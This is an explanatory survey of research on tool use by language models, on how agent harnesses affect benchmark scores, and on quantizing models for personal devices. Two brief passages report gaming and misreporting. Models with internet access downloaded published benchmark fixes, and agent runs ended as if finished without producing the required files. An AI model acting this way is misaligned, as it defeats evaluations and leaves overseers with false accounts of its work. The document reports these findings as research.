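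Toolformer, published by researchers at Meta in 2023, was an early model trained to call tools. The researchers had a language model insert possible calls, such as a calculation or a Wikipedia search, into ordinary text. They ran the calls and kept those whose results helped the model predict the words that followed. Training on the resulting text taught the model when a tool was useful, without people marking each place by hand.

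Developers now train models on whole tasks that involve many tool calls, often through reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final result. Many models also have a separate output format for tool calls, so the harness can distinguish them from other text.

Choosing among many tools is itself a retrieval problem. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulates services in 42 subject areas, with tools that overlap, sometimes have inaccurate descriptions, and change over time, as they might in a large company. Systems had to complete tasks without being told which tools to use. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, completed 42.3% of the tasks. Its search found 90% of the tools it needed, but only 20% of the tools it found were needed. Without Codex, GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of the tasks and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B completed 27.0%.

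### How far small models get with tools

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested 16 open-weight models and GPT-5 on 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. All the tasks use the same eight tools and an invented database, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. The first level needs no tools, the second needs one call, and the third needs two linked calls. At the fourth level, the model has to choose its next step based on a result. At the fifth, it has to combine several sources that may conflict, and at the sixth, it has to carry out a long plan within a set of constraints. The table shows the percentage of successful runs for eight of the open-weight models and GPT-5.

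| Model | Parameters | No tools | One call | Two linked calls | Choosing a branch | Several sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 0.27 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 80 | 44 | 39 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2 billion | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4 billion | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | 8 billion | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
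| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 | 26 billion | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

Models with 2 to 8 billion parameters do well on one tool call or two linked ones. This supports Belcak and colleagues' argument that small models could handle most of an agent's narrow, repetitive steps. Success falls sharply for both these models and GPT-5 once the next step depends on an earlier result.

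Gemma 4 and GPT-5 both completed about 60% of all runs, but Gemma 4 cost about a fifteenth as much per completed task when it ran on a desktop Mac. The tie depends partly on the level without tools, where Gemma 4 leads by 20 points. All of GPT-5's failures there came from one summary task, mostly because it used technical terms that the automatic marking did not recognise. In the runs that compare the two models directly, Gemma 4 averaged 53.3% over the five levels with tools and GPT-5 averaged 56.7%. With only five tasks per level, that difference could easily be chance. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer among the best models.

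Size predicts success poorly within this range. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral did worse than the 8-billion-parameter version at every level, and Karmakar and Chatterjee have no clear explanation. Another model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 93% on single tool calls but only 16% on two linked calls, perhaps because its call format didn't work well with the test software. A small model's score can therefore depend as much on its compatibility with the software as on its ability.

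The two leading models also failed in different ways on long plans. Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and tried to use nonexistent tools in 36%. GPT-5 never called a nonexistent tool, but it often stopped early or wrote a plan and didn't carry it out. On one long task, adding an instruction to submit the final answer raised the 8-billion-parameter Ministral from zero successes in five runs to five in five. The same instruction didn't help four other models, because they failed before they had an answer to submit.

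### When strong models write tools for weak ones

*The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured what tools add when the model stays the same. Its main test, WebArena, has tasks on copies of five kinds of website, including an online shop and a discussion forum. Without extra tools, the model has to click and type as a person would. A tool can replace a long series of clicks with one request, such as a search of the shop's orders. People wrote one set of tools, GPT-5-mini wrote a second and GPT-4o wrote a third. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without extra tools and with each set.

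| Model | Human-written tools | GPT-5-mini's tools | GPT-4o's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.5 → 49.9 | 52.9 → 50.9 | 39.2 → 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.3 → 38.9 | 46.2 → 46.0 | 26.0 → 27.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.1 → 22.5 | 24.4 → 28.6 | 11.0 → 13.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 26.2 → 42.7 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 32.8 → 30.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | 16.6 → 31.2 | 35.3 → 40.2 | 23.6 → 22.9 |

The starting scores differ because each set of tools came with its own agent software, so only the difference between the two scores in a column shows the tools' effect. Human-written tools raised every model's score by 12 to 20 points. They connect directly to the websites' systems and cover a wide range of functions.

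Tools written by a model reliably helped only weaker models. GPT-5-mini's tools raised the scores of the three models that had done worse than it without tools, but barely changed GPT-5-mini's own score and slightly lowered GPT-5's. GPT-5-nano was the only model that gained from GPT-4o's tools on both WebArena and a second test with more visual tasks.

To check this, Lou and colleagues had different models write the tools for two of the websites. On the discussion forum, GPT-5-nano completed 17.5% of the tasks without tools, 24.6% with tools from GPT-4o, 27.2% with tools from GPT-5-mini and 29.8% with tools from GPT-5. GPT-5 itself completed 47.4% without tools, so its tools closed about 40% of the gap between the two models. Lou and colleagues describe this as a form of distillation. The stronger model's knowledge goes into a program that the weaker model can run, whereas ordinary distillation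 changes the weaker model's parameters.

This could be useful to someone with a local model, who could download tools written by a much stronger model and not need that model again. The tools have to be fairly simple, though. GPT-4o wrote many for long, specific tasks, such as searching for products and marking them as on sale, and the agents never used a large share of them. Short tools for common actions were easier to combine. Large collections of tools also lengthen the model's input, even when some of the tools go unused.

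### Whether models question their tools

Tools can give wrong results, so *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5 models would compare a tool's results with other evidence when sorting scientific papers into 40 subjects. The tool was a separate neural network trained to predict a paper's subject from its place in a citation network. It was often wrong, but it could also report a score meant to flag unreliable predictions.

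The 0.5-billion-parameter model made only about 0.3 valid tool calls per paper. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the tool's answer 60% of the time, compared with 97% for the 3-billion model and 98% for the 7-billion model. In 83% of cases, the largest model made a single call to get the prediction and never checked the reliability score.

Deferring to the tool generally helped. The 7-billion-parameter model was right about 26% of the time without the tool and 48% with it, averaged over three equally sized groups of papers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model deferred less and was less accurate than the tool alone, because its changes to the tool's answers usually made them worse.

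But the largest model also missed better answers. It would have been right 66% of the time if a perfect judge had chosen among its answers with the neural network, with a simpler tool and with no tool. The simpler tool listed the subjects of neighbouring papers in the citation network. On papers whose neighbours mostly shared their subject, it led to the right answer 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the neural network. Wang and Vemuri tried several rules for deciding when to ignore the neural network, but none helped much overall.

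In the study, larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, were no more critical of the tool's output than smaller ones. This doesn't show that all large models accept whatever a tool returns, because the study covered one family of older models and instructed them to consult a tool before answering. A retrieved document could cause the same problem if a model relies on it as readily as these models relied on the neural network.

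### Whether tools make size irrelevant

If tools made size irrelevant, the gap between a small and a large model would close once both had the same tools. The table shows this gap in results from Ning and colleagues and from Lou and colleagues. The first two rows give it in percentage points on Natural Questions, with 22 million documents and then with 264 million, so both models already have some retrieval at the start. The last two rows give the gap on WebArena without and with human-written tools.

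| Smaller and larger model | Added for both | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and 14B | More documents | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 14B | More documents | 15.8 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | Human-written tools | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 | Human-written tools | 26.4 | 27.4 |

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano are OpenAI's cheaper, and probably smaller, versions of GPT-5. GPT-5-mini with tools scores slightly higher than GPT-5 without them, but GPT-5 is still 11 points ahead when both have tools, so tools don't seem to fully replace size. Tools more than double GPT-5-nano's score, but they don't narrow its gap with GPT-5 when both have them, so the weakest models don't necessarily gain the most.

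Model size made little difference in one of these experiments. With the citation tool, the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters both came within about two percentage points of the tool's own accuracy, because they only had to call it and copy the answer. A calculator or a database query can work the same way, and a model with a few billion parameters is often enough to use one.

More commonly, the model must still make choices itself, for example what to search for, which result to believe and what to do next. Small models can make many of these choices on short tasks. Working tools and a modest increase in size were not enough on AgentFloor's long plans, where every model had the same eight tools and the best open model succeeded in 16% of its runs and GPT-5 in 10%.

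## How much the software around the model adds

A model with tools also depends on its harness, the software that runs the tools. Studies that keep the model fixed and change the harness disagree about how much the harness matters. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) found differences of up to 44 percentage points for one model. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that changing the harness usually altered no more results than rerunning the same one. Most of the very large effects come from a harness that doesn't suit the model. When the harness suits the model and the task is short, the choice of harness has little effect on the score, though it can still change the cost severalfold.

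### What a harness controls during a run

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that rejects valid dates. The harness first builds the model's input from the user's request, general instructions called the system prompt, and a description of each tool. Liu and Han measured the system prompt and tool descriptions at about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 7,000 in OpenCode, an open-source alternative, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness.

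The harness also determines which tools the model can use. mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, so the model has to write shell commands to search and edit files. Claude Code and OpenCode add separate tools for these jobs. If the model outputs a search request for the date-checking code, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and fixing a difficult bug can take more than a hundred turns.

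On each turn, the model has only the text that the harness sends it, which soon includes whole files and long test logs. mini-SWE-agent keeps everything and ends the run when the text no longer fits in the context window, the maximum length of the model's input. Claude Code and OpenCode automatically condense the older text.

The harness also has to handle problems during a run. If the model gives a wrong file path, the harness has to return a useful error message. It may also block a command that has already failed several times. If an answer breaks off at the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not.

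Finally, most harnesses end the run when the model signals that it has finished or when it reaches a limit on steps or time. A stricter harness might run the program's tests or check that the model has changed a file before ending the run.

### How errors compound

If a task takes n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result, then

chance of success = p^n

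A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. At 97% per step, the chance is only 5%. The chance of success falls to one half after about 69 steps at 99% and about 23 steps at 97%, so cutting the error rate from 3% to 1% lets the model complete tasks about three times as long with the same chance of success. A better model could achieve this, but so could a harness that caught and corrected two thirds of the mistakes.

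In real runs, agents can recover from many mistakes. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested agents on questions that require web searches and file reading. On the harder questions, agents that hit a tool error still gave the right answer in 38% to 57% of runs on average, depending on the harness.

Real runs can be worse than the formula suggests, because one mistake can lead to the same mistake again. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a model with 0.75 billion parameters that tried to list the files in a folder. The command failed because the folder's path contained a space. The model sent 274 such commands, 273 of them identical, and each failure added 113 tokens to its input until the context window was full. Retrying didn't help because the model saw nearly the same text each time and chose the same command.

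The same model completed most of the same task with a different harness, which had its own tool for listing folders. When the model began to repeat itself, the harness disabled the repeated call and cleared much of the history. The model then wrote the required file.

### What a harness can repair

Zhao and colleagues had two Claude models classify the causes of 1,100 failed attempts to fix software faults. In 35%, the agent got stuck or used up its budget, and in another 7% the exchange between model and harness broke down. A better harness can prevent many of these failures. In 33%, the agent changed at least one of the right files but got the fix wrong. A harness can run tests and show the model which ones fail, but the model still has to find the right change. In the remaining attempts, the agent edited the wrong files or didn't check its work properly. The two Claude models at first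 agreed on only 71% of the cases, so these shares are approximate.

Running out of room in the context window is one of the easier problems to fix. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The basic configuration kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. Once the input had filled half the window, the other configuration began cutting older tool results down to their beginning and end, keeping only the four newest in full. It also told the model to try something else when the model kept repeating a failed command.

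With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks in the basic configuration and 72 in the second configuration. With 262,144 tokens, the two configurations performed similarly. The second configuration's settings also helped three other models in the small window. Lewis built the harness and developed its settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks. The gain could still matter a lot to people who run models at home, because a long input needs memory their devices may not have.

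Shortening the history can also hurt performance. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where a model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. Context compression lowered the scores of Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4 to 5 points while cutting input tokens by more than half. These models had room for much more text than in Lewis's test, and the compression probably removed details they still needed.

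File tools raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents, which are separate model runs with their own instructions and history, added 5.9 and 4.5 points when Hu and colleagues designed them for this task. General-purpose subagents for jobs such as design and testing lowered the scores. All the components together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, nearly as much as switching to OpenCode or Claude Code.

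One reason was that agents divided their effort better. When rebuilding a program called jq, an agent in the basic harness ran the original 133 times to study it, and its version then passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. On another program, the agent in the basic harness made too few trial runs, only three, before it started to write. In the larger harness it made 45, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

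### What it can't repair

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation, while others required the agent to form and test a hypothesis, such as which ions a solution contained. In 68% of runs, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They revised a belief after a contrary result in only 26% of runs.

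The researchers also gave agents parts of earlier successful runs, which is far more help than a harness normally provides. In a machine-learning task with a known procedure, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the results. In tasks that involved hypotheses, agents improved only when they received an almost complete solution. A prompt that tells a model to weigh its evidence is therefore unlikely to help much if the model can't do so reliably.

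This study is also the strongest evidence that the model matters more than the harness. In a statistical model of which runs succeeded, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the field and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. But the researchers compared only two harnesses, both simple loops, and three models that differ greatly in ability (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b). A comparison of similar models in very different harnesses would have given the harness a larger share. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in the agents' reasoning, although it was one of the models being tested.

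### When changing the harness is like running it again

An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even when nothing has changed. Liu and Han therefore ran the same model in the same harness more than once and used the differences between runs as a baseline. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The agents had no internet access. In early trials with access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their runs.

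On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same model and harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. The table shows the percentage solved of 445 easier tasks, or 391 for Claude Opus 5.5. Where a cell has two figures, they are from two runs of the same model and harness.

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
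|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

These four models' average scores in Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by only 0.2 points, although one program's instructions are about twenty times as long as the other's. Claude Opus 5.5 scores only about two points higher in Claude Code, its own developer's product, than in either alternative.

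The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which does 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode. In 34 of its OpenCode runs, an answer broke off at the length limit and the harness did not prompt the model to continue. 33 of those runs failed. But OpenCode was the best harness for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. This 14-point lead shrank to less than two points on the larger set.

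A single run can mislead. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode. The difference was statistically significant, and a study with only that run would have reported it as a real effect. Liu and Han calculate that one run on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about five points four times in five.

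The harnesses differed more in cost. An agent that keeps its full history sends it again at every step, so the total input over n steps is about

n × P + a × n × (n − 1) / 2

where P is the length of the fixed instructions and a is the number of tokens each step adds. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps, so a harness with short instructions can still be expensive if it needs more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest tasks, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps and Claude Code took 104. If each step added 1,000 tokens, mini-SWE-agent would send about 10.0 million tokens and Claude Code about 7.1 million, despite its much longer instructions. In Liu and Han's measurements, too, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with this model.

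With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode, without a detectable gain in solved tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the costs were within 10% of each other.

### Why small models can depend heavily on the harness

Zhao and colleagues found much larger differences on the same benchmark. They tested three open-weight coding models in six harnesses on 100 tasks. GLM-4.7-Flash has 30 billion parameters and Devstral Small has 24 billion. Qwen3-Coder-Next has 80 billion, which is above the usual limit for a small model, although only about 3 billion are active. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each combination solved.

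| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| Devstral Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 |

Both studies used OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. For the first two models in this table, scores in those two harnesses differ by only two to four tasks, which fits Liu and Han's results. Each model scored lowest in either AutoCodeRover or Agentless, which restrict what the model can do at each stage. Zhao and colleagues also ran these two harnesses without some of their usual testing steps, so the low scores partly reflect the setup.

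Some of the other differences are still large. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, and 95% of its failures there were loops or exhausted budgets, compared with 32% in OpenHands. Devstral Small did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model. Each combination had only one run, so differences of a few tasks could easily be chance, but a gap of 41 tasks is unlikely to be.

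Poor combinations also waste computation. Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-agent used 88 million tokens per solved task. OpenHands with GPT-5 used about 1 million per solved task, by the researchers' estimate, and solved 70 tasks, more than any combination in the table. Of the 18 combinations, 13 solved fewer tasks and used more tokens per solved task than GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet did in OpenHands.

Wang and Huang tested even smaller models on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. Each model had to complete 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or writing a report from a set of records, and a program scored the files the model produced. The table shows average scores from 0 to 1, with runs that exceeded their time limit counted as zero. The model with 3.7 billion parameters is IBM's Granite, and the others are versions of Qwen3.5.

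| Parameters | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Wang and Huang built Mingbird, the winning harness, and designed it for small models on Windows computers. They also wrote the tasks, which follow the same patterns as the ones they used to develop it. Independent tests might show a smaller advantage. Most of mini-SWE-agent's failures came from its strict reply format, which the Qwen models often couldn't follow.

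In this table, the smallest model with Mingbird slightly outscores one six times its size with OpenCode. That result is fragile, because the smallest model scored only 0.50 and 0.43 when Wang and Huang ran it with Mingbird again. Mingbird's lead over goose with the same small model did hold when the test was repeated. Its advantage is smaller with a larger model and a stronger rival. With a model of 4.7 billion parameters, Mingbird scored 0.97 and pi scored 0.89.

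Wang and Huang designed Mingbird around checks that run before it accepts a model's claim to have finished, but switching them off had no clear effect on the score at any model size. There was good reason to include the checks, since 127 of the experiment's 357 runs left none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were done.

The rule against repetition mattered more. It blocks a tool after eight uses in a row, or the same call after four. Without it, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.41. Individual scores at this size change by 0.37 on average from one run to the next, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. However, on eight of the 18 tasks, the model wrote at least one required file only when the rule was on, and the reverse happened on none.

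### Whether stronger models need less help

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a harness to correct, so it might gain less from a better harness. Starace registered this prediction before testing it. He ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with three attempts at each question. One harness was a simple agent loop, another wrote a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The table shows the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst harness, excluding runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

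| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the difference shrinks from the weakest Anthropic model to the strongest, as Starace had predicted. On the harder ones, the strongest Anthropic model, Opus 4.7, has the largest difference. It answered 56% correctly in the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 gained little at either level, so large gains on harder questions don't seem to be a general rule for strong models.

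The 28-point difference is also uncertain, and it falls to 14 points if the failed connections count as wrong answers. The simple loop had a web browser instead of the web search that the other two harnesses used, so its lower score is partly due to its tools. The other two had the same tools, so they are easier to compare. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 75% with the planner, actor and rater and 86% with the simpler plan-first harness, so more elaborate software can do worse.

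Hu and colleagues found that how much the software around a model adds depends on the task. They ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 software faults, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Given Liu and Han's estimates of random variation, this decline could be due to chance. Among the DeepSeek models, the weakest gained almost nothing from OpenCode, the middle ones gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

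When rebuilding a whole program, only the strongest models gained consistently from OpenCode. On a set of open-ended tasks in existing software projects, consistent gains were also limited to stronger models, but the threshold was somewhat lower. Rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines of code, and a weak model may be unable to use the extra tools well over such a long run. Fixing a fault usually means editing a few files, and models have probably had a lot of training on such repairs, so the harness has less to add.

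### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

Harness effects became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, published two scores for Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, which is not tied to any company's models, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

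OpenAI concluded that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the benchmark has almost nothing left to measure. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% figure to compare models and said it was not claiming that Astra has artificial general intelligence. The Next Web published a sceptical article titled *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026).

That title overstates the case. Astra had to solve the puzzles in both harnesses, and the best model had scored only 0.5% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March. The higher score is good evidence of what Astra can do with software made for it, but not of how far it leads other companies' models, which would need equally well-suited software for a fair comparison. The lower score makes models easier to compare but may understate what people can get from Astra in practice.

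### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how much they vary the models and the harnesses. Zhao and colleagues compared models of fairly similar ability in harnesses that work in very different ways. The average number of tasks solved ranged from 25 to 53 across harnesses, but only from 33 to 44 across models. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models that differed more in ability, using harnesses that were more alike, and found that the harness hardly mattered. Neither result gives a general ratio between the importance of models and harnesses.

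Comparisons between harnesses also depend on whether the weakest one works properly with the model. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, a difference that reflects a faulty connection rather than a clever design. They also cite evidence that models trained on one harness's runs can lose up to 29 points in another. Small models are more likely to have such problems because they often can't adapt to an unfamiliar reply format or recover from an unhelpful error message.

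Harnesses that are not badly matched to the model may differ mostly in reliability and cost. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave three models six sets of tools that allowed much the same actions in different forms. Across 11,700 runs, each model solved about the same share of tasks with every set. But the chance that Qwen3-Coder 30B would solve a task in all nine attempts rose from 2% with only a command line to 9% with added tools for searching, viewing and editing files. Letting models write Python code in place of separate tool calls reduced steps by up to 42% and tokens by up to 56%.

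Reasoning settings may explain another part of the disagreement. Starace and Hu and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off, and so did Wang and Huang. A harness that makes a model plan its work could partly replace the reasoning it would otherwise do. Liu and Han found some evidence for this, though their 45 tasks are too few to rule out chance. When they turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in Claude Code and OpenCode. Studies run without reasoning may therefore overstate how much a harness adds for people who leave it on.

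## Fitting a capable model on a phone, laptop or gaming card

Longer reasoning, tools and a good harness are useful on a personal device only if the model fits in memory and generates text fast enough. Simple arithmetic gives good estimates of memory use and speed, and shows why developers store parameters in so few bits. Using fewer bits makes models smaller and faster but reduces accuracy somewhat, mostly on long tasks.

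### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's parameters, in bytes, is

N × b / 8

where N is the number of parameters and b is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually release models at 16 bits, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB. At 1.125 bits per parameter, it takes 3.8 GB.

PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, used this kind of compression on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and released the result in July 2026. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* describes two versions. The 1-bit version is 3.9 GB and fits on a phone. The ternary version, in which each parameter has one of three values, is 5.9 GB in theory but takes about 7.2 GB with current software.

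The device also needs memory for the model's cache of earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, the model card for the ternary version, reports peak memory use of 8.7 GB with 10,000 tokens of text and 14.7 GB with 100,000, an increase of about 0.07 GB per thousand tokens. This increase is small for a model of its size because only 16 of its 64 layers have a growing cache. If all 64 did, the cache alone would need about 27 GB for 100,000 tokens. Storing the cache in 4 bits instead of 16 lowers the 100,000-token peak to 10.1 GB.

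Memory is tightest on phones. A single app on a 12 GB iPhone can use only about 6 GB. squ0sh's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit* reposts PrismML's measurements for the 1-bit version, in which memory use peaks at 5.9 GB with 4,000 tokens in Apple's MLX software and 6.3 GB with 10,000. A 4-bit cache would make room for roughly 20,000 tokens, about the size of the small window in which Lewis's harness settings made a large difference.

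### How fast it can write

To write one token, a dense model has to read all its parameters from memory. Its speed therefore can't exceed

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can read from memory each second. The table compares this limit with PrismML's measurements. The phone runs the 1-bit version and the other two devices run the ternary one. The phone's bandwidth is an estimate based on its type of memory, and the other two are the makers' figures.

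| Device | Bandwidth | Read per token | Limit, tokens per second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | 77 GB/s | 3.9 GB | 20 | 11 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Pro chip | 307 GB/s | 7.2 GB | 43 | 26 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,792 GB/s | 7.2 GB | 249 | up to 134 |

All three reach a little over half the limit. The rest of the time goes to unpacking the compressed parameters, reading the cache and other work.

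Mixture-of-experts models are much faster for their size. Shivam reports in *Perplexity may have a way to run LLMs on consumer hardware* that Perplexity, an AI search company, compressed Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from about 70 GB to 19.4 GB. The model has about 3 billion active parameters, so it reads only about 1.7 GB per token. An M5 Pro could therefore generate at most about 180 tokens per second, compared with 17 for an ordinary 4-bit version of the dense Qwen3.6-27B, which is 17.6 GB. But all 19.4 GB must still fit in memory, which rules out phones even though they could read 1.7 GB quickly enough.

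Software can get around the limit by producing several tokens each time it reads the model from memory. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the ones it accepts. PrismML reports 204 tokens per second with a related method on an RTX 4090, an older gaming card with a bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s. Reading a 5.9 GB model once per token would limit that card to 171 tokens per second.

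Prompt reading is instead limited mainly by how fast the chip does arithmetic, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens together. PrismML measured 393 tokens per second on the M5 Pro and 111 on the iPhone. At those rates, the roughly 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code would take 42 seconds on the laptop and two and a half minutes on the phone. The 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent would take the phone about 7 seconds.

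Long reasoning is a bigger problem on a phone. The iPhone generated about 672 tokens for each 1% of battery charge, and The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that the chip slowed slightly after a little over five minutes. An answer of 11,400 tokens, the average for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at high effort on competition mathematics, would take almost 18 minutes and use 17% of the battery.

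### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each parameter with the nearest of a few allowed values. The software splits the parameters into groups, often of 128. It chooses a scale for each group, divides each parameter by that scale and rounds the result to an allowed whole number. When the model runs, the chip multiplies each whole number by its group's scale.

The table shows four parameters rounded by three methods. The scale is 0.043 for the 4-bit version (whole numbers from −8 to 7), 0.28 for the ternary version (−1, 0 or 1), and 0.18 for the 1-bit version (−1 or 1).

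| Original | 4-bit | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| −0.12 | −0.13 | 0 | −0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.18 |
| −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

The 4-bit values are close to the originals, but the 1-bit values keep only the sign, so a parameter near zero becomes as large as any other in its group.

If each scale takes 16 bits and a group has 128 parameters, the storage per parameter is

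log₂(number of allowed values) + 16/128

This gives 1.125 bits per weight for the 1-bit version and 1.71 for the ternary one. Current software stores each ternary value in 2 bits, which brings the ternary version to 2.125 bits per weight and its file to 7.2 GB.

Rounding each parameter separately lets errors build up. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds a layer's parameters one column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate. At about 2 bits per parameter, even this loses a lot of accuracy, and developers get better results by training the model further. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes a method of this kind. It measures how much rounding each layer would harm the model and gives the more sensitive layers more bits. It then searches for good rounded values, fixes them, and trains only the scales and a few other settings so that the model's probabilities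 match those of the original, as in distillation.

A final stage trains the rounded values. Such training usually runs the model with the rounded values but keeps a precise copy of each parameter and applies every adjustment to that copy. Most adjustments are too small to change the rounded value, but enough of them in one direction can move it from 0 to 1. This adapts the model to the rounding errors.

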